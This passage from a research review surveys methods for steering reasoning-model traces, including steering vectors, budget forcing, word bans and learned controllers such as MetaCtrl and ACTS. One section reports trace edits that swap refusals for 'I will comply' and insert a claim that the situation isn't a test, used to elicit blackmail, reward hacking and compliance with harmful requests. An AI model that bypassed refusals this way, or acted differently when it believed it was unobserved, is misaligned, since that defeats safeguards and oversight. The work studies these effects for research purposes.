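Most of the improvement came from filtering. With the shorter limit, filtering without the topic step raised accuracy to 49.6%. Vectors from equally small random samples of paragraphs averaged 42.5%, the same as SEAL, so the gain came from which paragraphs the filter kept. This gain may be slightly inflated, because Zhuang and colleagues chose the cut-off of eight in ten by comparing scores on MATH-500 itself.

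A check can be genuine even if its repeat rate is low. A model that has a 20% chance of rechecking at a given point still rechecks in those 20% of cases. The rate also depends on how researchers identify checks. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, cut correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B just before paragraphs that began with "Wait". The model expressed doubt again at the start of the next paragraph in 96.5% of continuations. The model was different, but much of the instability may come from counting any paragraph that contains a keyword as a check.

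### Shorter traces and token limits

SEAL's apparent 12.6-point accuracy gain under the longer limit probably has more to do with the token limit than with better reasoning. Without steering, raising the limit increased accuracy from 18.2% to 60.8%, so many of the model's failures were unfinished traces. A vector that shortens traces lets more of them finish, even if the reasoning is no better.

Vitenko's tests support this explanation. They allowed longer traces, which averaged 5,602 tokens on MATH-500 without steering. On 400 other questions from the same source, a tuned version of SEAL reduced token use by 18.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points.

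Vitenko's own method, VERS, builds its vector by editing text. One network describes a hidden state in words, and another turns a description back into a hidden state. When the model is about to doubt its work, the description typically ends by predicting a word like "Wait". Vitenko replaces that prediction with one about continuing the solution, converts both versions back into hidden states, and takes the difference. The vector is the average of these differences over 35 points in a single trace. VERS adds it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

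With Qwen3-1.7B, VERS saved 45.8% of tokens on grade-school word problems and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, it saved 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. On 128 competition problems, it saved only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. Random vectors of the same size didn't shorten traces, so the savings depend on the vector's direction. But asking the model to be concise saved 34.9% of tokens on the grade-school problems with almost no change in accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues likewise found that a prompt to reflect less shortened responses nearly as much as SEAL did, although they describe reflection as hard to control with prompts.

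The losses on hard problems probably come from removing checks that were needed. On MATH-500, accuracy didn't change on the easiest of the five difficulty levels but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether a useful check was about to start, but neither of the two selective versions Vitenko tried improved the balance between accuracy and length.

Making the model check less also has a different effect from making it stop. In another experiment, Vitenko waited until the model had given the same trial answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue normally. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

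### Proposing the same answer again

Many of the checks that these methods remove come after the model has stated an answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, define an answer proposal as a sentence that states a candidate answer at which the model could plausibly stop. "So the jacket costs 100 euros" would count, but "Maybe it's 100" wouldn't. They used a language model to find proposals in about 9,400 rollouts from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

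| Model | Rollouts with only one distinct answer | Proposals in those rollouts | Proposals in rollouts with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 11.2 |

About 87% of rollouts thus contained a single answer, which the model kept proposing. Cheng and colleagues report an average of about eight proposals across all rollouts, while those with only one answer averaged 6.4. The repetition also occurred on easier problems. In single-answer rollouts on grade-school word problems, Olmo proposed its answer 8.6 times on average.

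This fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that after a model commits to an answer, it often questions that answer but rarely changes it. But the only answer a model proposes can still be wrong, and in the other 13% of rollouts the model changed its answer at least once. A method that always stopped at the first proposed answer would lose any corrections made in those rollouts.

### From stated confidence to backtracking

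Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model stops once it is confident enough. To test this, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" to each proposal and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. They then computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state of 100 proposals with low stated confidence from that of 100 with high stated confidence.

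For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average state at earlier proposals from the average state at final ones. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed 52% to 62% of earlier proposals, compared with at most 2% of final ones. This direction should therefore be good at controlling whether the model backtracks.

The confidence direction was about as good, even though Cheng and colleagues hadn't built it from examples of backtracking. They added or subtracted each direction at the last token of a proposal and measured the change in the probability that the next token was a backtracking word:

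| Model | Confidence added | Confidence subtracted | Commitment added | Commitment subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −22 points | +36 points | −30 points | +26 points |
| Qwen3 32B | −22 points | +42 points | −24 points | +40 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 points | +40 points | −38 points | +43 points |

Subtracting the confidence direction lowered stated confidence by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the ten-digit scale, while subtracting the commitment direction lowered it by only 0.3 to 0.6.

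The two directions are nearly at right angles, and the words closest to each suggest how they differ. In Olmo, the confidence direction runs from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless". The commitment direction runs from "However" and "Therefore" towards the start of the end-of-thinking marker. The commitment direction may therefore mostly affect the next word, without changing how the model would rate its answer.

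Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might only distinguish late proposals from early ones. When Cheng and colleagues largely balanced the two groups of proposals by position in the trace, the direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking. A direction they built from the probability of a backtracking word steered backtracking even better but barely changed stated confidence, so the confidence direction doesn't just track that probability.

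They report no test with random vectors. However, adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects on backtracking, which general damage to the model wouldn't easily explain.

A model that is less likely to write "Wait" may still keep thinking. At proposals where the model had originally backtracked, one strong push lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 percentage points, but the share of continuations that ended the thinking phase within 128 tokens rose by only 10 to 26 points. Appending a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is 100" raised that share more, by 16 to 44 points.

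### Longer and shorter traces at similar accuracy

Cheng and colleagues then steered at every token after a proposal until the model finished. Each cell in the next table compares these continuations with unsteered ones. The first two figures are the changes in the number of further proposals and in tokens after mid-trace proposals. The third is the change in accuracy, averaged over mid-trace and final proposals.

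| Model | Confidence added | Confidence subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −6.2 proposals, −1,906 tokens, −0.6 points | +6.0 proposals, +3,472 tokens, +0.2 points |
| Qwen3 32B | −2.0 proposals, −618 tokens, −0.6 points | +4.9 proposals, +2,183 tokens, −0.7 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −4.4 proposals, −1,446 tokens, 0.0 points | +3.3 proposals, +1,877 tokens, −1.2 points |

On average, adding the confidence direction removed about 4.2 proposals and 1,300 tokens with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it added about 4.8 proposals and 2,500 tokens, with no clear benefit. Much of the checking that steering adds or removes therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy.

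The accuracy result is somewhat weaker because about half of the tested proposals were final ones, where little could change, so the loss after mid-trace proposals may be up to twice as large. The result also depends on the steering strengths, which Cheng and colleagues picked to keep accuracy roughly constant. At higher strengths, accuracy could collapse. Subtracting the direction from Qwen3 at twice the chosen strength lowered accuracy by 41.2 points, and many traces grew extremely long.

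In ordinary use, the positions of the proposals are unknown. When Cheng and colleagues added a small amount of the direction starting at the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Only Olmo's drop in accuracy was clearly larger than chance would explain. When steering started after 5,000 tokens, traces were 3% to 10% shorter and the changes in accuracy were within the margin of error. This suggests that early confidence can hurt accuracy, since the model may still need to reject its first approach.

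### Between answer belief and execution

Confidence in an answer is part of answer belief, but steering the confidence direction also affects execution by changing whether the model checks again or stops.

The confidence direction seems to make the model keep whichever answer it has just proposed, whereas the yes/no vector that Cox and colleagues used pushes it towards a particular answer. If the jacket trace has reached the wrong answer, "so the jacket costs 100 euros", adding confidence should make the model more likely to stop there. It would also make the model more likely to keep the correct answer if the trace had reached "so the jacket costs 75 euros".

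Cheng and colleagues tested both cases on questions where the same model sometimes reached a right answer and sometimes a wrong one. These are the totals for the three models, calculated from their counts:

| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended in a correct answer | Correct proposals that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 58 of 652 (8.9%) |
| Confidence added | 97 of 744 (13.0%) | 45 of 652 (6.9%) |
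| Confidence subtracted | 136 of 744 (18.3%) | 73 of 652 (11.2%) |

Adding confidence made the model less likely to abandon both wrong and right answers, and subtracting it did the opposite. The differences are small and come from repeated samples of fewer than 200 proposals in each column, so they may partly be noise. If real, they would explain why accuracy hardly changes overall. Unlike the attempts to steer towards correctness, this method works without identifying the right answer, so it can't supply one.

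It also isn't clear that models use this direction to decide when to stop. In Olmo and Qwen3, hidden states at final proposals tended to lie further along it than those at earlier proposals, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. The correlation was zero in the distilled model, although steering worked there too. Cheng and colleagues also saw traces in which the model settled on an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem. High confidence may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for a model to stop.

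### Giving a base model the timing of a reasoning model

All these vectors change how often a reasoning model does something it already does. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, ask whether the model from which it was trained could already do the same things and only lacked the timing. To find out, they built hybrids in which a base model writes the text while a reasoning model decides when to steer it:

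1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token.
2. If they disagree, a small sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's hidden state and assigns it to one of 5 to 15 categories of reasoning.
3. The hybrid adds the vector for that category to the base model's hidden state, and a small network sets the strength. The base model then chooses the token.

The researchers trained the vectors to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed. They did not change the base model's weights.

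They compared two ways of making reasoning models. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models had learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. The distilled R1 models had learned by imitating traces from the much larger R1. QwQ-32B had a mixture of both kinds of training. The results on MATH-500 were as follows:

| Reasoning model | Base model alone | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Share of gap recovered |
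|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
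| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but their results average 11% only if QwQ is included. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities the base model already has, whereas distillation also teaches new ones. The three 32-billion-parameter rows are the best evidence for a difference, because they share a base model and have gaps of similar size. The hybrids steered 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 12% to 24% for the distilled ones. The models trained by reinforcement learning therefore differed from their base models less often, which would make them easier to imitate by any method.

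The choice of vector mattered. In tests with two Open-Reasoner-Zero models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Using a random category at each point recovered only 20% to 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse.

However, some of the recovered gap may not reflect reasoning ability. On grade-school word problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69%, while the 14-billion-parameter one scored 77%. The larger model probably lost points for other reasons, such as failing to follow the format or to stop properly, and steering may have fixed some of those problems.

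The distilled models' scores are also surprisingly high. Venhoff and colleagues report 93.4% on MATH-500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with at most 2,048 tokens, while Zhuang and colleagues measured 60.8% for the same model with twice that limit. Differences in sampling and grading may explain part of this discrepancy. But if 93.4% is too high, the gap is smaller than reported and the hybrid closes a larger share of it.

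In the hybrid, a trained reasoning model reads every token and marks each place where it would have written something else, so the base model also isn't reasoning on its own. Shen and colleagues similarly had a larger model supply a few of a small model's tokens, but the reasoning model here can supply only a category and a strength.

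## Inserting text and using a controller

Inserting text is simpler than using steering vectors, which require access to a model's hidden states. The software only has to pause generation, add some words to the trace and let the model continue. On the jacket problem, the software could add "Wait" after the model writes 100 euros, which might prompt a check, or "Next," which might move the model on to the cut. The proof-search prompt was also only text, but the model read it before starting the trace, so its wording couldn't depend on what the model then wrote.

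### Budget forcing

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on 1,000 questions with worked traces, then controlled the length of its thinking using a method they call budget forcing. If the trace reaches a maximum length, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. If the model is about to stop too early, the software blocks the marker and appends "Wait". In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

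The table shows what happened when they blocked the marker twice and appended different words:

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Marker blocked, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

On AIME's 30 problems, the model solved one more problem with "Wait" than with any of the other words tested. Blocking the marker six times raised the score to 56.7%, two more problems than without intervention, but by then accuracy had levelled off. Blocking it too often could also send the model into repetitive loops.

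*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that appending "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. The model switched back and forth between answers on some problems, but on most the answer barely changed, and the model often repeated it. Cheng and colleagues' rollouts suggest the same, since most contained only one distinct answer.

The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking to the limit on trace length. A low limit cuts off traces before the model has solved the problem, so accuracy rises with the limit. That doesn't show that extending a finished trace would help.

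Muennighoff and colleagues also found that longer traces can be less accurate. They sampled traces until one fell below a length limit, and accuracy dropped as they raised the limit. They suggest that the model tends to be on the right track from the start in short traces, while long ones contain more mistakes and backtracking.

### Banning "Wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for the model to generate any of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe". On three mathematics competitions, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B used 13% to 31% fewer tokens, and their accuracy changed by −2.2 to +6.0 points. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, used 40% to 60% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell on every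 benchmark, by 1.8 to 7.3 points.

The ban didn't stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root and checked its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times.

Under the ban, three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to the smaller models' training by distillation, since the 32-billion-parameter model had learned through reinforcement learning instead. But the models also differed in size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training method and size.

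A later test suggests that banning words can hurt the performance of large distilled models too. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, banned nine words that express doubt in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen models, and performance dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "let me verify" instead. A word ban therefore suppresses checking only partly, and the drop may understate how much the models rely on checking.

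### Adding doubt to failed traces

Kim and colleagues also tested whether inserting an expression of doubt could help a model recover from a wrong solution. They collected every wrong solution that Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base produced in eight attempts at each problem from three mathematics benchmarks. They cut each solution at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and sampled four continuations. In some conditions the model continued from the cut, and in others they first inserted a short sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

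The doubt sentences recovered around 15% of the wrong solutions. Recovery was less common after later cuts, but it fell fastest without an insertion, to nearly zero at the 90% mark. Doubt therefore had its largest advantage over plain resampling late in the trace. The wording mattered little, though "Wait" did slightly better than "Hmm". An expression of doubt worked even without a request to reconsider.

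The advantage over resampling is real, but doubt may not be the cause. The experiment did not include a neutral sentence, such as "Let me continue," for comparison. These base models often failed by getting stuck in a loop, and any new sentence might interrupt one. In one trace, the model was still repeating the same identity at "Step 245". Also, at the 90% mark, a model that simply continues has little left to write except its answer, while an inserted question prompts it to write more.

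The experiment also started only from wrong solutions, so it couldn't measure how often the inserted text would turn a correct answer wrong. When Sun and colleagues inserted a similar sentence on every problem, it made far more answers wrong than it corrected.

Reasoning models' own doubts aren't well targeted either. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine places where four reasoning models expressed doubt without any visible error. Depending on the model, only 16% to 37% of these doubts came when the reasoning was on a wrong path.

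### An instruction at the start of the trace

An inserted sentence can also restate what the user asked for. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) places a first-person instruction in the trace, as though the model had written it. If the user wants an itinerary without commas, the trace begins with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

The researchers tried inserting such text at the beginning of the trace, at its end, and after words such as "wait". Inserting it at the beginning worked best. On IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with checkable instructions, this raised accuracy by 5.7, 5.0 and 6.7 points in R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by 3.0 points in QwQ-32B.

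Part of this gain comes from simply repeating the instruction. Putting a reminder in the prompt also helped, and for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model the insertion was only 1.9 points better, so including a reminder seems to matter more than where it is placed.

The difference was sometimes larger on a test in which the data for a task contained an unrelated instruction that the model was supposed to ignore:

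| Model | No reminder | Reminder in the trace | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

The figures measure how often the model ignored the stray instruction. For QwQ-32B, the reminder worked better in the prompt, but all four models did best with it in both places. Performance on the main task hardly changed.

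In these tasks, the user has already stated the requirement, but the model may overlook it. Inserted text can't supply a missing step in a calculation unless someone already knows the step.

### Steering text at random positions

Another experiment compared three ways of editing traces in progress. It covered five behaviours, including blackmail, noticing that a test is under way, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). The edits worked as follows:

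- **Targeted substitution** looked for phrases such as "I should refuse" and replaced them with fixed text such as "I will comply".
- **Random insertion** added the same kind of fixed text at random positions, on average once every 10% of the trace.
- **On-policy resampling** regenerated the text from just before a target phrase until the phrase no longer appeared.

Random insertion generally did best. Targeted substitution was competitive only on reward hacking. Resampling hardly helped, apparently because the model expressed the same intention in other words. The resampling result doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues' results with on-policy sentences, because they selected sentences with a particular new meaning, whereas resampling here only removed a phrase.

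Random insertion did better than targeted substitution, but this doesn't show that targeting is unnecessary, because the substitutions relied on a crude detector that matched fixed phrases. Of 30 failed attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, 83% failed because the detector missed a refusal worded differently, such as "I should decline". Part of random insertion's advantage also came from intervening more often, since it usually made all the edits it was allowed, while substitution could act only when one of the phrases appeared.

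The inserted message, a statement that the situation isn't a test, also made sense almost anywhere in the reasoning. Timing should matter much more for corrections like "Now take a quarter off 100," which helps on the jacket problem only after the model has computed the new price and before it answers.

### Controllers

*AlphaOne* (2025) criticises budget forcing for adding a couple of "Wait" tokens while neglecting the wider thinking budget. It argues that a method should plan both the length of the thinking phase and the places where the model slows down. A learned controller can make such decisions while the trace develops:

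1. The reasoning model writes until the end of a paragraph, where the software pauses it.
2. A second model, the controller, reads the question and the trace so far, then chooses an action.
3. The software appends the text for that action to the trace.
4. The reasoning model continues, and the loop repeats until the thinking phase ends.

Training changes only the controller. Because the controller works with text alone, researchers can pair it with other reasoning models afterwards.

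### MetaCtrl

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, use a controller with 4 billion parameters and four possible actions:

| Action | What the software adds |
|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing |
| Fast think | A request to keep only the essential derivation and avoid repetition |
| Skip think | A request to use the minimum necessary reasoning and move to the answer |
| Stop think | A statement that the reasoning is sufficient, with a request to conclude |

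They trained it by reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the reasoning model. For each problem, the pair generated eight traces. Each wrong trace received a reward of −1, and each correct one received

1 + 0.5 × (L_max − L)/(L_max − L_min)

where L is the number of tokens the reasoning model wrote, and L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest lengths among the correct traces for that problem. Only correct traces can therefore earn a bonus for being short.

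Suppose a group of four traces on the jacket problem contains one wrong trace and three correct ones of 200, 400 and 600 tokens. The correct traces receive rewards of 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and the average reward over all four is about 0.69. Training makes the actions in a trace more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. Here even the longest correct trace is above the average, so training makes its actions more likely.

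The controller mostly learned to leave the trace alone. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it chose "continue" 0.6% of the time before training and 77.2% afterwards. General-purpose models without this training were worse controllers, often because they shortened the trace too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.2% to 76.4%.

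The next table gives averages over four mathematics and science benchmarks. The set of benchmarks differs slightly between models, and the Llama averages are calculated from the results on each benchmark.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | With MetaCtrl | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −46% |
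| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.3% | 54.1% | −54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −54% |

The token savings transferred well to models not used in training. When the controller shared one GPU with a Qwen3 model, answers took 57% less time on average, even though the controller had to read the trace repeatedly.

The accuracy gains are less certain. Wen and colleagues had the reasoning models always choose the most probable next token, to match the papers that supplied their baseline results. This setting can make reasoning models much less accurate. In tests by Kim and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems with it and 70% to 80% with ordinary sampling. MetaCtrl may therefore be recovering some accuracy lost to the setting.

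The AIME 2024 result also looks like luck. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with the chosen reward and between 30.7% and 44.0% with four other reward settings. Two of those four did better than the chosen reward on MATH-500.

### ACTS

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACTS, a method that gives the controller more choices. The user sets a token budget. Before each step, the controller receives the remaining budget and picks one of seven strategies: understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarize or conclude. It also writes a short phrase to open the step, such as "Wait, let me verify" for a check or "Alternatively, suppose" for exploration.

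If the reasoning model had just rechecked 80 × 1.25 in the jacket trace and 40% of the budget remained, the controller could choose "execute" and write "Next,". The reasoning model would then have to finish the sentence. "Next," makes a new step more likely, but the model still has to work out the step.

Training had two stages. A language model labelled the steps of 5,768 DeepSeek-R1 traces with strategies and extracted the opening phrases. The researchers made several versions of each trace with different remaining budgets, and trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to imitate the choices. They then used reinforcement learning with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. If b is the share of the budget left at the end, negative when the trace has overspent, the reward was

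correct answer: 1 + 0.5 × min(b, 0)

wrong answer: −0.5 × |b|

A correct answer that exceeds the budget by 20% earns a reward of 0.9. A wrong answer that leaves 40% of the budget unused earns −0.2, which discourages the controller from stopping too early. Small deviations from the budget carry no penalty. Unlike MetaCtrl, ACTS gives no bonus for a correct trace that finishes well within the budget.

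Each cell below gives accuracy without and with ACTS, then the change in tokens:

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.6% → 82.8% (−53%) | 92.6% → 85.2% (−57%) | 97.2% → 95.2% (−37%) |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% → 36.7% (−38%) | 51.3% → 60.0% (−37%) | 76.0% → 73.3% (−25%) |
| AMC | 63.1% → 65.1% (−53%) | 83.1% → 79.8% (−43%) | 89.2% → 86.7% (−20%) |
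| OlympiadBench | 42.5% → 45.9% (−64%) | 59.6% → 58.1% (−51%) | 67.7% → 66.5% (−27%) |
| Graduate-level science | 18.2% → 30.1% (−59%) | 38.9% → 46.8% (−48%) | 58.8% → 58.6% (−32%) |

ACTS helped the weakest model most. It lowered accuracy on three of five benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model and on all five for Qwen3-8B, though most of the losses were small. The same controller worked with a Llama-based reasoning model, where it saved 18% to 20% of tokens and changed accuracy by −2.5 to +0.6 points. Xia and colleagues picked the budgets in the table from trials on these same benchmarks, so the trade-off between accuracy and tokens saved would probably be somewhat worse on new problems.

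Generating fewer tokens doesn't always reduce computation. With the two larger models, ACTS needed about 74% of the usual computation for generating text, by the researchers' estimate. With the smallest model, it saved almost no computation because the controller is bigger than the model it controls.

Wen and colleagues report that MetaCtrl clearly beats ACTS, but they gave ACTS only 5,000 tokens on AIME 2024. Xia and colleagues had used about 10,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and when they halved that budget, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 42.7%.

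### Better reasoning or better stopping

MetaCtrl's actions can only leave the reasoning alone, shorten it or end it, and none prompts the model to check its work or try a new approach. If MetaCtrl corrects an answer, the most likely explanations are that the model finished before running out of tokens, escaped a loop, or stopped before it could abandon a correct result. When Wen and colleagues added a "check" action, accuracy and token savings both got worse on every benchmark they tested. With the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, accuracy on the science questions fell from 42.4% to 38.2%, and token savings fell from 58% to 30%.

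ACTS's largest gain, on the science questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably came more from finished answers than from better reasoning. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, but the model alone scored 18.2%, so many of its traces must have ended without a usable answer. Getting the model to finish and pick an option could account for much of the rise to 30.1%. Better reasoning could still explain the other gains, because ACTS can also prompt the model to check its work or try new approaches.

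One of the paper's examples asks for the smallest multiple of 450 whose digits are all zeros and ones. Without a controller, the model found the correct answer, 11,111,111,100, but kept looking for something smaller. It then miscounted the ones in 10,111,111,100 and gave that instead, after 11,178 tokens. With ACTS, the model checked the first number several times and stopped. The checks may have helped, but stopping at the first number would have been enough to get the right answer.

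Xia and colleagues also grouped the saved tokens by how ACTS affected the answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 28% of the savings came from problems where ACTS corrected a wrong answer, and less than 5% came from problems where it made a right answer wrong. They take this as evidence that the controller doesn't simply cut traces short. However, they made the comparison at the smallest budget at which ACTS matched the model's usual accuracy, so it probably made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. The newly wrong answers would account for few of the saved tokens if their original traces were short.

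A comparison with DEER, which stops a trace once the model is confident in a trial answer, is more informative. These averages over the five benchmarks are calculated from the results of Xia and colleagues:

| Model | DEER | ACTS |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.0%, 5,030 tokens | 66.0%, 4,630 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2%, 8,530 tokens | 76.1%, 7,620 tokens |

For Qwen3-8B, the controller was no more accurate than the stopping rule, DEER, though it used about 11% fewer tokens. For the weaker model, it was nine points more accurate than DEER. Some of that difference may reflect better reasoning, but DEER could also be bad at choosing when to stop this model, which scored 65.1% without any intervention.

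Tests on AIME 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter model give the best evidence that ACTS does more than end the reasoning at a good point. The model alone scored 51% with traces of 13,000 tokens. With the controller choosing strategies, it scored 59% in about 10,000 tokens. When random strategies replaced the controller's choices, accuracy was 39% to 44% and traces averaged 11,000 to 13,000 tokens. So the choice of strategy matters even when traces are long. But part of the gap between random and chosen strategies comes from the harm done by bad choices, because random strategies did worse than no controller.

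Another test again suggests that the controller helps by choosing when to stop. When the researchers removed the remaining budget from the controller's input, accuracy never rose above about 54%, and traces grew to about 11,000 tokens. With the budget included, the controller reached 60% accuracy in 8,200 tokens. The controller's input had always included a budget in training, so removing it may also have made its other choices worse.

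Neither paper reports a controller that can only continue or stop. Training one with the same reward and comparing it with the full version at equal length would show how much the other actions add.
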